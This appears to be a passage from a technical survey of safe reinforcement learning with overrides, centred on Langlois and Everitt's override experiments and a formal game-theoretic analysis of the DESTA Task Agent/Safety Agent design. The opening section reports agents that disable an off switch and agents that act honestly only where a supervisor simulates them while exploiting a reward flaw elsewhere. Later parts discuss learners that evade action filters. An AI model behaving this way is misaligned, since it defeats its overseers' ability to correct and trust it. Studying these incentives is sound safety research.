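*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that Sarsa adapts to modifications and Q-learning does not, and suggested that this is because Sarsa learns on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. Langlois and Everitt later showed that this explanation is wrong, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores modifications. Whether an algorithm adapts depends on the equation it solves in the limit.

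Their main experiment gives the agent a chance to deceive. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and a random slip reverses its choice 10% of the time. In either place, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw adds 1 in each. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, for a reward of −3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The table adds each policy's expected reward without discounting and the results of two further tests.

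| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables its off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

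An honest agent that chose reality and completed the task would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies score higher by behaving well where the supervisor looks and cheating where cheating increases their reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cheat where the supervisor can see them, get caught almost every time and never adjust. Langlois and Everitt argue that these agents are preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see that the reward function has a flaw.

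The two further tests come from Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic. No algorithm behaves well in both. An agent that ignores such changes to its own behavior leaves the switch alone but drinks the whisky, while one that takes them into account avoids the whisky but disables the switch.

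These environments are tiny. The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require every action to be executed in every state infinitely often. A strict override breaks that condition because it never lets an unsafe action through. Q-learning then gets no data about that action, and the theorem no longer predicts what the learner will propose. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a larger learner evaded a trained action filter by finding inputs that defeated it.

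The results also depend on which action the learner records. Q-learning ignores an override if its data contain the executed action. If they contain the proposed action, the override becomes part of the kernel P, and Q-learning takes it into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the proposed action would be enough to make Q-learning avoid the bottle in the whisky test. SAILR also records the proposed action and attaches a penalty to it, so that even an algorithm that would otherwise ignore the override learns to avoid it.

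## Giving the safety objective to a second agent: the formal setup (2021)

SAILR's designers wrote its intervention rule and supplied the backup policy that takes over. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2021) replaces both with a second learner. In its Distributive Exploration Safety Training Algorithm, a Task Agent learns to earn the environment's reward while a Safety Agent, which can take control at any step, learns to keep the safety cost low. The design draws on animal reflexes such as the diving reflex, which overrides the body's normal regulation when oxygen runs short.

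The Safety Agent needs the environment to provide a safety cost, but it does not need a model of the environment, a list of unsafe states or a ready-made backup. It learns what is dangerous from that cost, so an untrained Safety Agent cannot be relied on to prevent the first accidents.

### Two agents, three policies

The game starts from an ordinary MDP with states S, actions A, kernel P(s′ | s, a), reward R(s, a) and discount factor γ. The environment also charges a safety cost L(s, a). On top of this, Mguni and colleagues build a Markov game with the tuple

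(N, S, A, A_safe, P̂, R₁, R₂, γ).

- N is the pair of agents.
- A is the Task Agent's action set.
- A_safe is the Safety Agent's action set, which is a subset of A.
- P̂ is the game's kernel, which takes the state and both agents' actions.
- R₁ is the Task Agent's reward function and R₂ is the Safety Agent's.

For example, a delivery robot on a canal towpath can go straight, turn or stop, and its designer allows the Safety Agent only to stop it. Because A_safe is a subset of A, the Safety Agent can take only actions that are also available to the Task Agent.

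The Task Agent has one policy, π₁(a | s), which may be stochastic. The Safety Agent has an action policy, π_safe(s), which gives the action it would take, and an intervention policy, g(s), which is 1 if it takes over and 0 if it does not. The action policy is deterministic because a random exploratory move beside the canal could itself cause the accident. Against a fixed Task Agent, this restriction does not lower the best return the Safety Agent can achieve, since it then faces an MDP, and an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

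The implementation does not follow the model strictly. Mguni and colleagues train all three policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns randomised policies. Their pseudocode also samples the safe action and the intervention decision from probability distributions.

### One step of play

1. In state s, the Task Agent proposes an action a₁.
2. The Safety Agent's action policy proposes a₂.
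3. The intervention policy chooses between them.
4. The environment receives only the chosen action. It returns the next state, a task reward and a safety cost.
5. Each policy learns from the same record of state, executed action and next state, but with its own reward attached.

Let I be 1 if the Safety Agent takes over and 0 if it does not. The kernel is then

P̂(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) = (1 − I) P(s′ | s, a₁) + I P(s′ | s, a₂).

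I is always 0 or 1, so the formula switches between its terms rather than averaging them. Suppose turning puts the robot in the canal with probability 0.2 and stopping never does. If the Task Agent proposes a turn, the probability that the robot ends up in the canal is 0.2 without an override and 0 if an override stops it.

The paper is inconsistent about what the intervention policy observes. Mguni and colleagues write the policy as a function of the state alone, including in the pseudocode, but they describe it as observing both proposals before it decides whether to intervene, and they count this as a key feature of the method. Suppose that at a certain spot on the towpath, the Task Agent goes straight 95 times out of 100 and turns towards the water the other five. An intervention policy that observes only the state must stop the robot every time or never, while one that also observes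 the proposal can stop just the five turns.

### Two objectives

The agents maximise separate expected returns,

V₁ = E[ Σ γᵗ R₁ ] and V₂ = E[ Σ γᵗ R₂ ],

where the rewards at each step are

R₁ = (1 − I) R(s, a₁) + I R(s, a₂)

R₂ = −[ (1 − I) L(s, a₁) + I L(s, a₂) ] − cI.

The Task Agent receives the task reward for whatever action the environment executes, even if the Safety Agent chose it. Unlike SAILR, DESTA therefore does not penalize the Task Agent for an override. An override lowers the Task Agent's return only if the substitute action earns less or leads to a worse state.

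The Safety Agent minimizes the safety cost of the executed actions, whichever agent chose them, plus a fixed intervention cost c for each time it takes over. Its objective does not include task reward. The intervention cost is its only reason to leave the Task Agent in charge, so it has to find the steps at which taking over prevents enough harm to outweigh c.

Mguni and colleagues call the two goals "fully decoupled", which is true of the reward functions because neither contains the other agent's goal. The returns remain coupled, however, because both depend on the same executed actions.

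Some details of the Safety Agent's objective need tidying before anyone could implement it:

- The safety cost L is a list of functions, one per type of violation, so the formula needs a rule for combining them, such as adding them up.
- Mguni and colleagues equate the discounted sum of a 0-or-1 cost with the probability of a violation. In general it is the expected discounted number of violations, so a robot that falls in twice counts for more than one that falls in once. The two quantities are closely related under Wagener and colleagues' definition, which charges the cost only once.
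- The objective makes c a constant, while the pseudocode allows it to vary with the action.
- One passage adds the intervention cost to the reward instead of subtracting it, which would pay the Safety Agent to interfere. This is presumably a misprint, because the objective and the pseudocode both subtract it.

The Task Agent may also be a fixed policy. Mguni and colleagues treat this as a main use of DESTA, because it lets a designer add safety to a controller that already does its job well. As in the derivation of a best response, averaging over the fixed policy leaves the Safety Agent with an ordinary MDP, in which the null choice leads to s′ with probability Σ π₁(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). The agents have to account for each other's adaptation only when both are learning.

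### Point by point against the classical game

| | Classical two-agent Markov game | DESTA |
|---|---|---|
| **Who moves when** | Both agents choose simultaneously at every step | The Task Agent proposes an action at every step, and the Safety Agent decides whether to replace it |
| **Who affects the next state** | In general, both | Only the agent whose action the environment executes |
| **Action sets** | Need not be related | The Safety Agent's set is a subset of the Task Agent's |
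| **What rewards depend on** | The state and both actions | The state and the executed action, and for the Safety Agent also whether it intervened |
| **What acting costs** | Whatever the reward functions include, possibly nothing | Nothing extra for the Task Agent, c per intervention for the Safety Agent |
| **Policies allowed** | Randomised for both | Randomised for the Task Agent; a deterministic action policy and a yes-or-no intervention policy for the Safety Agent |

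Mguni and colleagues stress that, unlike in "classical MGs" (Markov games), their Safety Agent takes control only in the states it chooses. This is a real difference in how the agents behave, but it may not place DESTA outside the classical definition of a Markov game.

### A null action makes the game an ordinary one

Mguni and colleagues define I as 1 whenever a₂ belongs to A_safe, but the kernel is defined only for a₂ in A_safe. Read literally, the printed tuple makes I always 1, so the Task Agent never acts. The formula needs a value of a₂ that means "do nothing".

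So add a null action ∅ to the Safety Agent's set, which becomes A₂ = A_safe ∪ {∅}. Write e for the executed action:

e(a₁, a₂) = a₁ if a₂ = ∅, and a₂ otherwise.

The kernel and the rewards are now

P̂(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) = P(s′ | s, e(a₁, a₂))

R₁(s, a₁, a₂) = R(s, e(a₁, a₂))

R₂(s, a₁, a₂) = −L(s, e(a₁, a₂)) − c if a₂ ≠ ∅, and −L(s, a₁) if a₂ = ∅.

Each is a function of the state and the joint action, and the transition probabilities still add up to 1 for every joint action, which is all the classical definition requires. DESTA is therefore a two-agent Markov game (S, A, A₂, P̂, R₁, R₂, γ) when the intervention policy depends only on the state. Both agents act at every step, though one of them often plays ∅.

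The Safety Agent's two policies also merge into one, which plays ∅ where g(s) = 0 and π_safe(s) where g(s) = 1. Conversely, any deterministic policy over A₂ splits into such a pair. Deciding first whether to act and then which action to take gives the same best result as choosing once from A₂, because the better of ∅ and the best other action is the best action in A₂.

For the robot, a small table can show the whole game in a given state. Each cell lists the Task Agent's reward, then the Safety Agent's, and omits the state.

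| | Safety Agent: ∅ | Safety Agent: stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Task Agent: straight** | R(straight), −L(straight) | R(stop), −L(stop) − c |
| **Task Agent: turn** | R(turn), −L(turn) | R(stop), −L(stop) − c |
| **Task Agent: stop** | R(stop), −L(stop) | R(stop), −L(stop) − c |

The right-hand column is the same in every row, because a proposal has no effect once the Safety Agent overrides it. Most Markov games lack this pattern. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, neither player has a move that makes the other's choice irrelevant.

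Because of that pattern, DESTA has far fewer unknown transition distributions than a general game of the same size. If the Task Agent has ten actions and the Safety Agent has the same ten plus ∅, a general Markov game can have 110 different distributions in each state, one for each joint action. DESTA has at most ten, one for each executed action. The pattern also lets all three policies learn from the same records. If the Task Agent turns and the robot falls in, the Safety Agent learns what turning does there without trying it.

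Under this pattern, the two agents cannot produce any behaviour that one agent could not produce alone. The executed actions follow the Task Agent's policy in states where g(s) = 0 and π_safe in states where g(s) = 1, and these two policies combine into a single policy μ for the original MDP. The Task Agent's return V₁ is the value of μ, while V₂ is minus the discounted safety cost of μ, less c times the expected discounted number of interventions. The split changes which agent chooses each action, and for what reward.

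Mguni's later work makes the same formal move. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a designer can add a "zero action" and apply standard methods. They object that when doing nothing is best in most states, a standard learner has to search the whole action set in each of those states to discover this. Their method, LICRA (Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm), uses one policy to decide whether to act, so that a second policy has to learn good actions only for the states where acting is worthwhile.

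The argument is strongest when actions are continuous. A policy that draws a motor force from a bell curve will almost never draw exactly zero, so doing nothing needs a separate decision. If there are only three discrete actions, adding "do nothing" as a fourth makes little difference. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues report that LICRA outperformed standard methods on a simulated lunar lander, a driving simulator and a portfolio problem, which is evidence that the separation can help a learner.

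The null action differs between the two methods. LICRA has one agent with one objective, and its null action sends a zero to the environment, such as no thrust. DESTA's null action sends whatever the Task Agent proposed. DESTA thus combines two distinct ideas. It separates deciding whether to act from deciding which action to take, which LICRA does with a single agent, and it separates the task objective from the safety objective.

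### If the Safety Agent sees the proposal first

The embedding above assumes simultaneous moves. An intervention policy that reacts to the proposed action requires splitting each time step in two.

1. In state s, only the Task Agent has a choice. It proposes a₁, nobody earns anything, and the game moves to a new state (s, a₁), which records the proposal.
2. In state (s, a₁), only the Safety Agent has a choice. It plays ∅ or an action from A_safe, both agents receive their rewards, and the environment draws the next ordinary state s′ from P.

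Each half-step needs a discount factor of √γ, so that a full step still discounts by γ. The rewards arrive half a step late, so the designer divides them by √γ to compensate. If γ is 0.81, for example, the half-step discount factor and the divisor are both 0.9. The towpath robot's game grows from S states to 4S, because the construction adds three more for each original state, one per proposal.

The result is a turn-taking game like chess, which the classical definition covers. DESTA therefore fits the classical model under either reading of what the Safety Agent sees, although the two readings give different games that can have different solutions.

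### Games in which control switches between players

Game theorists had studied changes of control long before. Filar (1981), in *Ordered field property for stochastic games when the player who controls transitions*, analysed zero-sum games in which one player's action determines the transition in some states and the other player's in the rest. These became known as switching-control games. Filar says Maschler suggested the idea at a workshop in 1978. It was appealing because a player might be tempted to enter a state with high rewards but lose control over what happens next.

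The restriction makes such games easier to solve exactly. Filar proves that if the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are all rational, then the value of the game is rational and both players have optimal stationary strategies with rational probabilities. Stochastic games in general lack this property. In the snowball game, both players affect the transition, because play continues only if the runner hides and the guard waits. That game has an irrational value, (2 − √0.4)/1.8, even though all its data are rational.

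DESTA resembles a switching-control game in that one agent's action determines each transition. It differs in several ways:

- Filar fixes in advance which player controls which states. In DESTA, the Safety Agent decides this as it plays.
- In Filar's games, both players' actions affect the rewards in every state, even where only one of them controls the transition. In DESTA, an overridden proposal affects nothing.
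- Filar's games are zero-sum.

*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Turn-based Controllers* (Sayin, 2022) removes the zero-sum restriction from the definition. A game has turn-based controllers if, in each state, only one player's action affects the next state. The rewards can be of any kind, and the players can have different discount factors. Games in which players take turns and games in which one player controls every transition are special cases.

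The simultaneous version of DESTA fails this test because neither agent alone controls the state. If the Safety Agent plays ∅ on the towpath, the robot's next position depends on the Task Agent's action. If the Safety Agent plays "stop", the position depends on that action instead. Once the intervention policy g is fixed, however, the Safety Agent alone controls the states where g(s) = 1, and the Task Agent alone controls the rest. By choosing g, the Safety Agent therefore chooses which switching-control game the two agents play.

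The version with half-steps passes Sayin's test because the Task Agent alone controls the move from s to (s, a₁), and the Safety Agent alone controls the move from there to s′. Recording the proposed action a₁ in the state therefore turns DESTA into a general-sum game with turn-based controllers.

### Acting rarely because acting is costly

Mguni and colleagues took the Safety Agent's timing from impulse control, the branch of control theory that deals with occasional, costly actions. Bensoussan and Lions laid its foundations. The standard example is a firm managing its cash balance, which drifts up and down on its own. Every transfer to or from the bank carries a fixed fee, so ten transfers of 100 incur ten times the fees of one transfer of 1,000. The firm therefore waits until the balance is high or low enough to justify the fee, then moves a lump sum.

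Basei, Cao and Guo (2019), in *Nonzero-sum stochastic games and mean-field games with impulse controls*, extend this problem to several players in continuous time. A strategy in their game consists of an *action region*, the set of states in which the player intervenes, and an *impulse function*, which gives the size of the intervention in each of those states. In DESTA, the Safety Agent's action region is the set of states where g(s) = 1, and its impulse function is π_safe.

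Basei and colleagues also require the cost of intervening to be positive, because otherwise the game degenerates and players could improve their results by intervening all the time. The constant c has the same role in DESTA. If it were zero, the Safety Agent could take over in every state without penalty, and the Task Agent might never act.

The comparison has limits. In Basei and colleagues' game, every player intervenes occasionally in a process that otherwise runs by itself, and an intervention moves the state immediately. In DESTA, only the Safety Agent acts occasionally, and the process it interrupts is another agent that may be learning. Its intervention replaces one action, and the environment then responds as usual. Basei and colleagues also rule out conflicts by allowing no overlap between the players' action regions, while DESTA resolves them by always giving the Safety Agent's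 action precedence.

Discrete-time impulse control does not require a new kind of decision process either. *Impulse control in discrete time* (2008) connects the theory's special inequalities with standard dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration.

In *Stochastic Games with Minimally Bounded Action Costs*, Mguni (2024) later gave both players of a zero-sum Markov game this kind of control. For example, two firms might compete for market share through advertising campaigns that each have a minimum cost. Mguni proves that the game has a unique value and that a form of Q-learning converges to it. Players act in fewer states as the cost of acting rises, and the game reduces to the classical one as the cost goes to zero.

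Mguni represents inaction by putting a 0 in place of the missing action in the reward function and the kernel, so the 0 is again a null action. If the game has finitely many states and actions and the players move simultaneously, Shapley's 1953 theorem already guarantees that it has a value. The impulse-control treatment adds a description of when the players act and a learning method that uses this description.

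### Why the game is neither zero-sum nor a constrained MDP

DESTA is not zero-sum for any choice of R and L, although a task reward and a safety penalty might look like opposite interests. The bottom row of the robot's table is enough to prove this. If the Task Agent proposes "stop" and the Safety Agent lets it through, the two rewards add up to R(stop) − L(stop). If the Safety Agent overrides the proposal with the same action, they add up to R(stop) − L(stop) − c. These sums can't both be zero when c is positive.

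The same two cells show that the agents never have identical rewards, because R(stop) would have to equal both −L(stop) and −L(stop) − c. The argument works for any action in A_safe, so DESTA is always a general-sum game. The agents may agree on an empty stretch of towpath but disagree where a shortcut runs along the water's edge, since the Task Agent may get more reward for taking the shortcut and the Safety Agent for preventing it.

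For the same reason, minimax-Q is unsuitable for the Safety Agent. It would train the Safety Agent against a Task Agent whose objective is to drown the robot, when the actual Task Agent's objective is only to deliver parcels.

The game also differs from a constrained MDP because it keeps the safety costs but drops the budgets, so each agent solves an unconstrained maximisation problem. Neither agent weighs task reward against harm. The Safety Agent weighs harm against c, so the designer has to decide how much harm justifies an interruption, regardless of how the interruption affects the task.

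The example of a courier choosing between two roads, where only the fast road causes harm, shows how much the answers can differ. In DESTA, a Safety Agent that sees each proposed action compares the fast road's harm of 1 with the penalty c for intervening.

| | Fast road | Average daily reward | Average daily safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained MDP, budget 0.25** | One day in four | 7 | 0.25 |
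| **DESTA, c below 1** | Never | 6 | 0 |
| **DESTA, c above 1** | Always | 10 | 1 |

Lowering c makes the Safety Agent stricter, but here only c = 1 could give the compromise. Even at that value, where the Safety Agent is indifferent, a deterministic rule based only on the state and the proposal would treat every fast-road proposal alike. A designer with a specific harm budget therefore cannot simply convert it into an intervention cost and expect DESTA to meet it.

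A cap on interventions would not restore the missing budget. LICRA and Mguni's zero-sum game both have versions that limit how many times an agent may act, but that limit applies to the agent's own actions. A Safety Agent that had used up its interventions would have to let the next dangerous proposal through.

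## How the split changes what each agent has reason to do

In an invented example, a ferry crosses the same harbour every hour, and the Task Agent proposes to go fast or slow. A fast crossing gives a task reward of 10, but its wake damages moored boats, for a safety cost of 8. A slow crossing gives a task reward of 6 and damages nothing. The Safety Agent can override either proposal by sending a tug to tow the ferry across. A towed crossing gives a task reward of 2 and has no safety cost, but the Safety Agent incurs an intervention cost c of 3.

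Every crossing starts under the same conditions, whatever happened on the last one. The game therefore has one state, and the agents can compare rewards from single crossings instead of discounted sums. Each cell lists the Task Agent's reward, then the Safety Agent's.

| | Safety Agent: ∅ | Safety Agent: tow |
|---|---|---|
| **Task Agent: fast** | 10, −8 | 2, −3 |
| **Task Agent: slow** | 6, 0 | 2, −3 |

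### If the Safety Agent cannot see the proposal

Suppose the Safety Agent must decide whether to send the tug before it knows which speed the Task Agent will propose. If the Task Agent always proposes fast, the Safety Agent loses 8 per crossing without the tug and 3 with it, so it sends the tug. If the tug always comes, the Task Agent earns 2 whatever it proposes, so it has no reason to switch to slow. These policies are best responses to each other, so the tug tows the ferry on every crossing and the payoffs are (2, −3).

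No other outcome is an equilibrium. If the Safety Agent leaves even a few crossings untowed, the Task Agent gets more from going fast than from going slow, so it always proposes fast. The Safety Agent then does better by towing every time. The Task Agent can mix in some slow proposals without changing this result. Both agents would prefer an untowed slow crossing, which gives them (6, 0), but a Task Agent that expected no tug would go fast.

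A Safety Agent with a memory could do better by leaving the ferry alone until the first fast crossing and towing it forever afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Task Agent would then get 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 for going fast once, compared with 60 for always going slow. DESTA's Safety Agent cannot do this because DESTA's policies depend only on the current state.

### If it sees the proposal first

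Now suppose the Safety Agent sees each proposal before deciding whether to tow. If the Task Agent proposes fast, the Safety Agent gets −3 by towing and −8 by leaving the ferry alone, so it tows. If the Task Agent proposes slow, the Safety Agent gets −3 by towing and 0 by leaving the ferry alone, so it lets the ferry cross. The Task Agent therefore gets 2 by proposing fast and 6 by proposing slow. It proposes slow, and the payoffs are (6, 0).

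Permanent towing is still a Nash equilibrium in the narrow sense, but it relies on the Safety Agent towing slow ferries even though it would do better not to. It is no longer an equilibrium if each policy must be a best response from every state, including the one that records a slow proposal.

Observation works because it makes the override conditional on the proposal. Suppose the Safety Agent tows a fraction q of fast proposals and a fraction f of slow ones. Fast then earns 10 − 8q on average and slow earns 6 − 4f, so the Task Agent prefers slow only if

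2q − f > 1.

A Safety Agent that can't see the proposal tows fast and slow ferries at the same rate, so q = f, and the condition would require q to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Towing more often shrinks the advantage of fast over slow but never reverses it. A Safety Agent that never tows slow ferries deters fast crossings if it tows more than half of the fast ferries.

Mguni and colleagues describe the intervention policy in two ways, which therefore lead to different behaviour. The ferry is towed permanently if the policy depends only on the state, but crosses slowly without a tow if the policy also depends on the Task Agent's proposal. A larger environment would reduce this difference. If fast sailing brought the ferry close to rocks, and the Safety Agent took over whenever the ferry was near them, the Task Agent would have a reason to slow down earlier even though the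 Safety Agent observed only the ferry's position.

Deterrence also needs a suitable intervention cost, c. At c = 9, towing is worse for the Safety Agent than the damage, so it never tows. The ferry goes fast and the payoffs are (10, −8), whether or not the Safety Agent sees the proposal. At c = 0, the Safety Agent has no reason not to tow a slow ferry, and if it tows slow and fast ferries alike, the Task Agent has no reason to go slow. With observation, any c between 0 and 8 gives the same payoffs, (6, 0), because the Safety Agent never has to tow.

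Mguni and colleagues set the intervention cost c by hand for each task. Their revised paper lists 5 for a shortest-route problem, 0.1 for the grid world Frozen Lake, and 0.5 for both Lunar Lander and a Safety Gym environment. These values mean little without the safety costs for each task. In the harbour example, if the safety cost of the same damage were 0.8 instead of 8, an intervention cost of 3 would give the safety agent no reason to stop any fast crossing.

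### When the rescue pays

Suppose the tug is quicker, so that a towed crossing earns the Task Agent 7. If the Safety Agent sees proposals, the Task Agent earns 7 by proposing fast and 6 by proposing slow. It therefore proposes fast in order to be towed, and the payoffs are (7, −3). The Safety Agent can't do better by refusing to send the tug, because it would then lose 8 instead of 3, while the Task Agent would earn 10.

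The Safety Agent may have no reason to prefer a tow that deters dangerous proposals to one that rewards them. If a slow tug and a quick one are both harmless and each reduces its reward by 3, it is indifferent between them, because its reward ignores the task. Its arbitrary choice of tug then determines whether the Task Agent makes dangerous proposals. A safety reward that also counted lost task reward would favour the quick tug, which makes provoking a rescue worthwhile for the Task Agent.

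DESTA is less exposed to this problem than the ferry in one respect, because its Safety Agent can use only actions that the Task Agent also has. If the ferry's Task Agent could call the tug itself, it could earn 7 without making a dangerous proposal, and the Safety Agent would avoid losing 3. But the Task Agent would have no reason to prefer this, since provoking the tug also earns it 7.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this kind of tie *action aliasing*. They study safeguards that replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe proposals then lead to the same executed action, reward and next state, however far each was from the safe set. An accurate value estimate is the same for all of them, so the learner gets no signal to move its proposals towards the safe set.

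One example is a simulated quadrotor that has to balance, where the best action is safe. After 50 updates against a learned value function, the policy still proposed unsafe actions, and the corrected actions were not the best safe ones. Less accurate value estimates can reduce the problem, because their errors assign different values to actions that would otherwise be tied.

The usual remedy is to penalize the learner for each intervention, often in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the harbour example, any penalty above 1 makes a quick tow worth less than a slow crossing and restores the deterrent. Markgraf and colleagues point out that such a penalty changes the learner's objective. In DESTA, it would put a safety term back into the Task Agent's reward and give the designer another number to choose.

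### What the Task Agent learns from an override

Everything so far assumes that the Task Agent knows what happens to its proposals, but a learner has to find this out from its records. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four ways to record an override. The table applies them to a Safety Agent that let a few fast ferries through early in training but now tows every one, so the Task Agent's initial estimate for proposing fast is 10. The penalty, where there is one, is 2.

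| What the Task Agent records | Value of "fast" if a tow earns 2 | Value of "fast" if a tow earns 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposed action and reward** | 2, so it goes slow | 7, so it keeps proposing fast |
| **Proposed action and reward minus a penalty** | 0, so it goes slow | 5, so it goes slow |
| **Executed action and reward** | Still 10, so it keeps proposing fast | Still 10, so it keeps proposing fast |
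| **Both of the previous two** | 0, so it goes slow | 5, so it goes slow |

In the third row, each override adds a record that a tow earns 2, which is true but gives the Task Agent no information about proposing fast. Krasowski and colleagues see a case for this method with off-policy algorithms, since it assigns the reward to the action that produced it. In their experiments on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, adding a penalty for each intervention improved training.

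DESTA uses the third method. Its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, estimates the next state's value using an action drawn from the agent's own policy. This makes it similar to Virtual Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt proved ends up ignoring overrides.

With a discount factor of 0.9, such a learner would value fast at 100 and slow at 96. It would keep proposing fast and earn 2 per crossing, a discounted total of 20, although going slow would earn it 60. The payoffs would be (2, −3) even though the Safety Agent sees every proposal and would let a slow ferry pass. Langlois and Everitt's proof covers learners that store their values in tables, not neural networks, so this is only a prediction about DESTA.

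A learner that does respond to overrides may evade them, as in the off-switch test. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways it can do this. It can change its proposals so that they do not trigger the override (an adversarial policy incentive), or it can steer towards states where the override constrains it less (an adversarial state incentive). Going slow is a harmless case of the first. If the ferry could also move to a harbour beyond the tug's range and go fast there, it would do so because it responds to overrides.

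### Taking the Safety Agent away

A Task Agent that keeps proposing "fast" is safe only while the tug is on duty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes the same limitation in its method, a "shield" that checks each action against a formal safety rule.

The same paper offers a way to lose less task reward to overrides. The learner ranks several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. A Task Agent that ranked fast first and slow second would cross slowly and earn 6, with no tug and no need for deterrence. The shield can do this because the actions that break the rule are known in advance, whereas DESTA's Safety Agent has to learn them from the safety cost.

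Penalties for blocked actions are meant to teach the learner not to rely on the override, and the evidence on whether they succeed is mixed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes work by Saunders and colleagues in which a human blocked dangerous actions and the agent, penalized for them, learned over time to avoid them. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each blocked action brought a penalty of 100. When the experimenters removed the shield and ran the policies for 1,000 games, the agent trained without a shield outperformed all those trained with one.

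The paper's tentative explanation is that the penalty applies to actions that might lead to an accident later, while an unshielded agent experiences the accident itself. The unshielded agent learned from the very accidents the shield is meant to prevent. A compromise suggested in the survey is to make the shield strict early in training and then gradually withdraw it.

Reliance on the override matters only if the override will be unavailable after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* gives the example of an override that requires heavy online planning, which might be practical only during training. SAILR therefore trains its learner to do without one.

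Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, instead keep the override permanently. They first train a safety filter against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail, then train the task policy with the filter in place and deploy the two together. The task policy adapts to the filter without any extra reward terms.

A perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, provably does not distort competition between two players both committed to safe policies. If a player could do better with some other safe policy, the filter would let that policy through, so the player would already have had reason to adopt it during training. Replacements also come from the player's own actions, so triggering the filter can't achieve anything the player couldn't have done by itself.

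Wu and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two four-legged robots race to reach each other's touchdown line. In simulation, the method had a higher win rate than eight other safe-learning methods. This supports separating safety from the task when the filter stays on, but the game is a favourable test. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once, so an unsafe move is also bad for the task, whereas in the harbour the unsafe choice helps with the task.

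### The same crossing with a single agent

A single agent can make the same choice without a tug. With a penalty of λ per unit of safety cost, going fast earns 10 − 8λ and going slow earns 6, so the agent switches to slow when λ exceeds 0.5. A budget would make it mix the two speeds, as in the courier's case. If the safety cost can average at most 2 per crossing, the agent goes fast a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average.

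| Design | Crossing | Task reward | Safety cost | Intervention cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent, λ below 0.5** | Fast | 10 | 8 | None |
| **One agent, λ above 0.5** | Slow | 6 | 0 | None |
| **One agent, average budget of 2** | Fast one time in four | 7 | 2 | None |
| **Two agents, proposal hidden, c = 3** | Towed | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Two agents, proposal seen, c = 3** | Slow | 6 | 0 | 0 |
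| **Two agents, c = 9** | Fast | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| **Two agents, proposal seen, c = 3, tow earns 7** | Towed | 7 | 0 | 3 |

At its best, the two-agent design matches a single agent with a well-chosen penalty. An agent with a budget earns more than either, but each of its fast crossings does the full damage of 8.

The designs differ more when the stakes change. Suppose a fast crossing were worth 1,000, perhaps because the ferry was carrying a patient to hospital. A single agent would go fast unless λ exceeded 994/8, or about 124. With the budget of 2, it would still go fast a quarter of the time and average 254.5. The Safety Agent still compares 8 with 3 and sends the tug, so a Task Agent that anticipates this goes slow and gives up 994 to prevent damage of 8. Because the Safety Agent ignores the task reward, it would also accept damage of 8 at c = 9, even if going fast gained the task only 0.01.

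This insensitivity can also be an advantage. If the operator starts counting the ferry's earnings in pence instead of pounds, every task reward grows a hundredfold and a single agent's threshold for λ rises from 0.5 to 50, but the two agents behave as before. Ignoring the size of the task reward is reasonable when no reward should justify the harm, but wasteful when the harm is minor, such as a few scratched hulls.

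### What "fully decoupled" can mean

Mguni and colleagues' phrase "fully decoupled" is accurate for the reward functions, so the designer never has to say how many fares a damaged boat is worth, but it is not accurate for the agents' returns. With proposals visible, raising c from 3 to 9 changes only the Safety Agent's reward function, yet the Task Agent's return rises from 6 to 10 per crossing. Similarly, the Safety Agent's return falls from 0 to −3 when the value of a tow rises from 2 to 7, even though only the Task Agent's reward function includes that value. Mguni and colleagues list each agent's ability to learn to respond to the other as a strength of the method, and this would be pointless if their returns were independent.

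The conflict between speed and damage also remains, because it comes from the harbour and not from how the designer divides the rewards. With the split, the Task Agent no longer has to weigh 4 extra units of reward against 8 units of harm, and the designer no longer has to choose λ but does have to choose c. The override action determines how much the task loses in an interruption, and whether the Task Agent would rather avoid or provoke one. The order of moves determines whether a safe proposal protects the Task Agent from being overridden. Of these three, only c is a tunable number in the reward functions. The designer settles the other two, perhaps without noticing, by listing the Safety Agent's actions and deciding what its intervention policy can observe.

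## When the Safety Agent takes over: the rule, the proofs and the tests (2021–2023)

The ferry made every crossing under the same conditions, so its Safety Agent only had to compare the damage from one crossing with the price of one tow. In most environments, an action that does no harm now can make harm unavoidable later. Mguni and colleagues therefore have the Safety Agent compare expected long-term outcomes rather than immediate ones.

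### The intervention rule

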